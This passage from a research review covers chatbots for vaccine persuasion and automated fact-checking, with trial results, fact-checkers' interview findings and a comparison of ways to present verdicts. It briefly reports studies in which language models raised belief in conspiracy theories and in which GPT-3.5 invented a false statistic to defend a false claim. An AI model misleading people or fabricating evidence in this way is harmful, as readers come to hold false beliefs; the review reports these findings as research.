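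*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania, reports the largest such trial here. The researchers recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. Their children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical and other cancers, or the parents were unsure whether they had. The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group received no message, and another read about 600 words of official material. The other two talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The chatbot wrote in its usual style for one of these groups and in short, conversational messages for the other.

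Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year, from 0 to 100. The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference in average rating from the group that received no message, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings vary).

| | Effect immediately afterwards | Higher intention at 15 days | Higher intention at 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
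| Official material | 0.53 | Yes | Yes (0.17) |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | No | No |
| Chatbot, conversational | 0.33 | Yes | No |

None of the three increased the number of parents who reported vaccinating their child, although 45 days may be too short to arrange an appointment. More people dropped out of the chatbot groups, and only 893 parents answered the last survey, so the trial could have missed a small lasting effect.

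The result gives health services a good reason to compare any chatbot with a well-written page before paying for it. It provides little evidence about fact-checking, because the parents did not judge claims and the researchers did not test how they responded to wrong information. Longer access to a chatbot may work better. Sehgal and colleagues cite a school-based trial in China in which parents who could use a chatbot for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccine than parents who could not.

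Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, ran a study closer to fact-checking. They showed 543 adults in China the false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. Some corrections gave only evidence that the vaccine is safe, while others acknowledged common worries before answering them. A label attributed the correction to the chatbot DeepSeek, to China's National Health Commission or to no particular source.

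On a seven-point scale, belief that the vaccine is safe averaged 5.65 after the corrections that answered worries and 5.34 after the others. Corrections labelled as coming from the health authority scored 0.41 points higher than those labelled as coming from the chatbot. Both effects are small, and the experiment can't show how much the corrections helped because every participant saw one. These "two-sided" messages also differ from the opposing arguments in the earlier experiments because they state a conclusion instead of leaving it to the reader.

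Every correction in that experiment was true, which matters because language models can also mislead people. In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative. A later correction reversed the increase.

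Conversation may not teach people to judge the next claim either. The full title of *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) adds that such dialogues "build no lasting discernment skills". The proposal to replace verdicts with dialogue is meant to clarify a claim, so this doesn't count against it, but a service shouldn't expect its users to need it less over time.

### What professional fact-checkers ask for

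Professional fact-checkers want to be able to repeat a check, which requires more than a convincing explanation. Warren and colleagues interviewed ten of them in mid-2024, and all ten stressed links to the sources, data and tools behind a verdict. One Polish fact-checker avoided paid tools so that readers could repeat her work. To make its checks repeatable, an automated system would need to publish its search terms, the sources it checked and its reasons for choosing its evidence, as well as the passages it cites.

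They also wanted original evidence, such as official records and datasets, instead of another outlet's account. For the capsaicin claim, that would be the trial report rather than a news story about it.

Several found certainty scores useless on their own. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another wanted to know the reason for the doubt, for example that a key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers. Technical detail did not meet this need. One journalist had followed a tool's link to a 20-page paper on deep learning and could not understand it.

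The fact-checkers disagreed about whether the tool's explanations had to be faithful to how it worked. Some would accept a simple account that they could show to readers, even if the software worked differently, while others feared that the tool might describe a method it had not used. They also disagreed about verdict labels. Labels are quick to understand, but organisations such as Full Fact in the UK publish verdicts of a sentence or more, which can identify the part of a claim that is wrong.

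They used AI mainly for tasks other than deciding the verdict. Six used tools that monitor social media or debates for claims worth checking. A Nigerian journalist who used Full Fact's debate tool had noticed that it often picked out numbers and words such as "highest" and "best". If he was right, the tool would be more likely to flag "the most effective flu vaccine ever" than "garlic prevents colds", which has neither. Others used chatbots to question long documents, summarise finished articles or write video scripts. They were much more sceptical about letting software decide whether a claim was true. Six described bad experiences using chatbots to find evidence.

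### Choosing how to present a result

| Presentation | Example for the capsaicin claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Refuted" | Tested, mostly as a baseline |
| Verdict with evidence on the page | The verdict, with the neck-pain trial's result below it | Tested on general claims; readers use the evidence heavily |
| Evidence on both sides | The shingles trials for, the neck-pain trial against | Tested on general claims and exam problems; fewer wrong answers accepted, but more right ones doubted |
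| Stated uncertainty | "Refuted, but based on one trial of this strength" | Tested as percentages, explanations and tentative wording; little sign that it helps people spot errors |
| Referral to a clinician | "Ask a pharmacist whether this patch suits you" | Tested only indirectly, through disclaimers |

Readers respond to certainty scores. In the 2026 experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, people used 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of the others. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. A service should publish certainty scores only after checking that verdicts marked "90%" are right about 90% of the time.

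That experiment also tested an explanation of why the model was uncertain, which is close to what the fact-checkers had requested. Some readers found the explanation contradictory. One "false" verdict came with a certainty of 31%, which a reader could easily take to mean that the claim was probably true. A short reason tied to the evidence, such as "only one small trial", may work better, but the experiment did not test this.

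Tentative wording may go unnoticed. In *But it sounded confident*, an experiment on chatbot advice about symptoms, people tended to see the chatbot as confident whether its wording was confident or tentative. They often recognised inaccurate advice and trusted it less. Disclaimers were not consistently related to whether people would seek a second opinion. Referring readers to a doctor in every answer is likely to be similarly unreliable, because readers can't tell from the referral which answers are risky. A referral is more useful when it includes the reason and the question to ask, as in "Ask your doctor to check your mother's vitamin D level, because the verdict depends on it."

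For most claims, the best-supported default format is a one-sentence verdict with the deciding passage and its source directly below. Presenting arguments for both sides suits claims on which good studies conflict. When the evidence is clearly on one side, a model asked to argue the other can invent support. In Si and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 defended a false claim about a baseball manager by changing his place in the all-time rankings from fifth to third.

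A builder can test these choices by showing the same claims to several groups, with a different presentation for each group and some verdicts made wrong on purpose. The builder should report separately how many right verdicts people accepted and how many wrong ones they rejected, since an average would hide the difference. Because the test exposes people to false health information, the builder should correct every wrong verdict before participants leave and check a few weeks later that they remember the correction.
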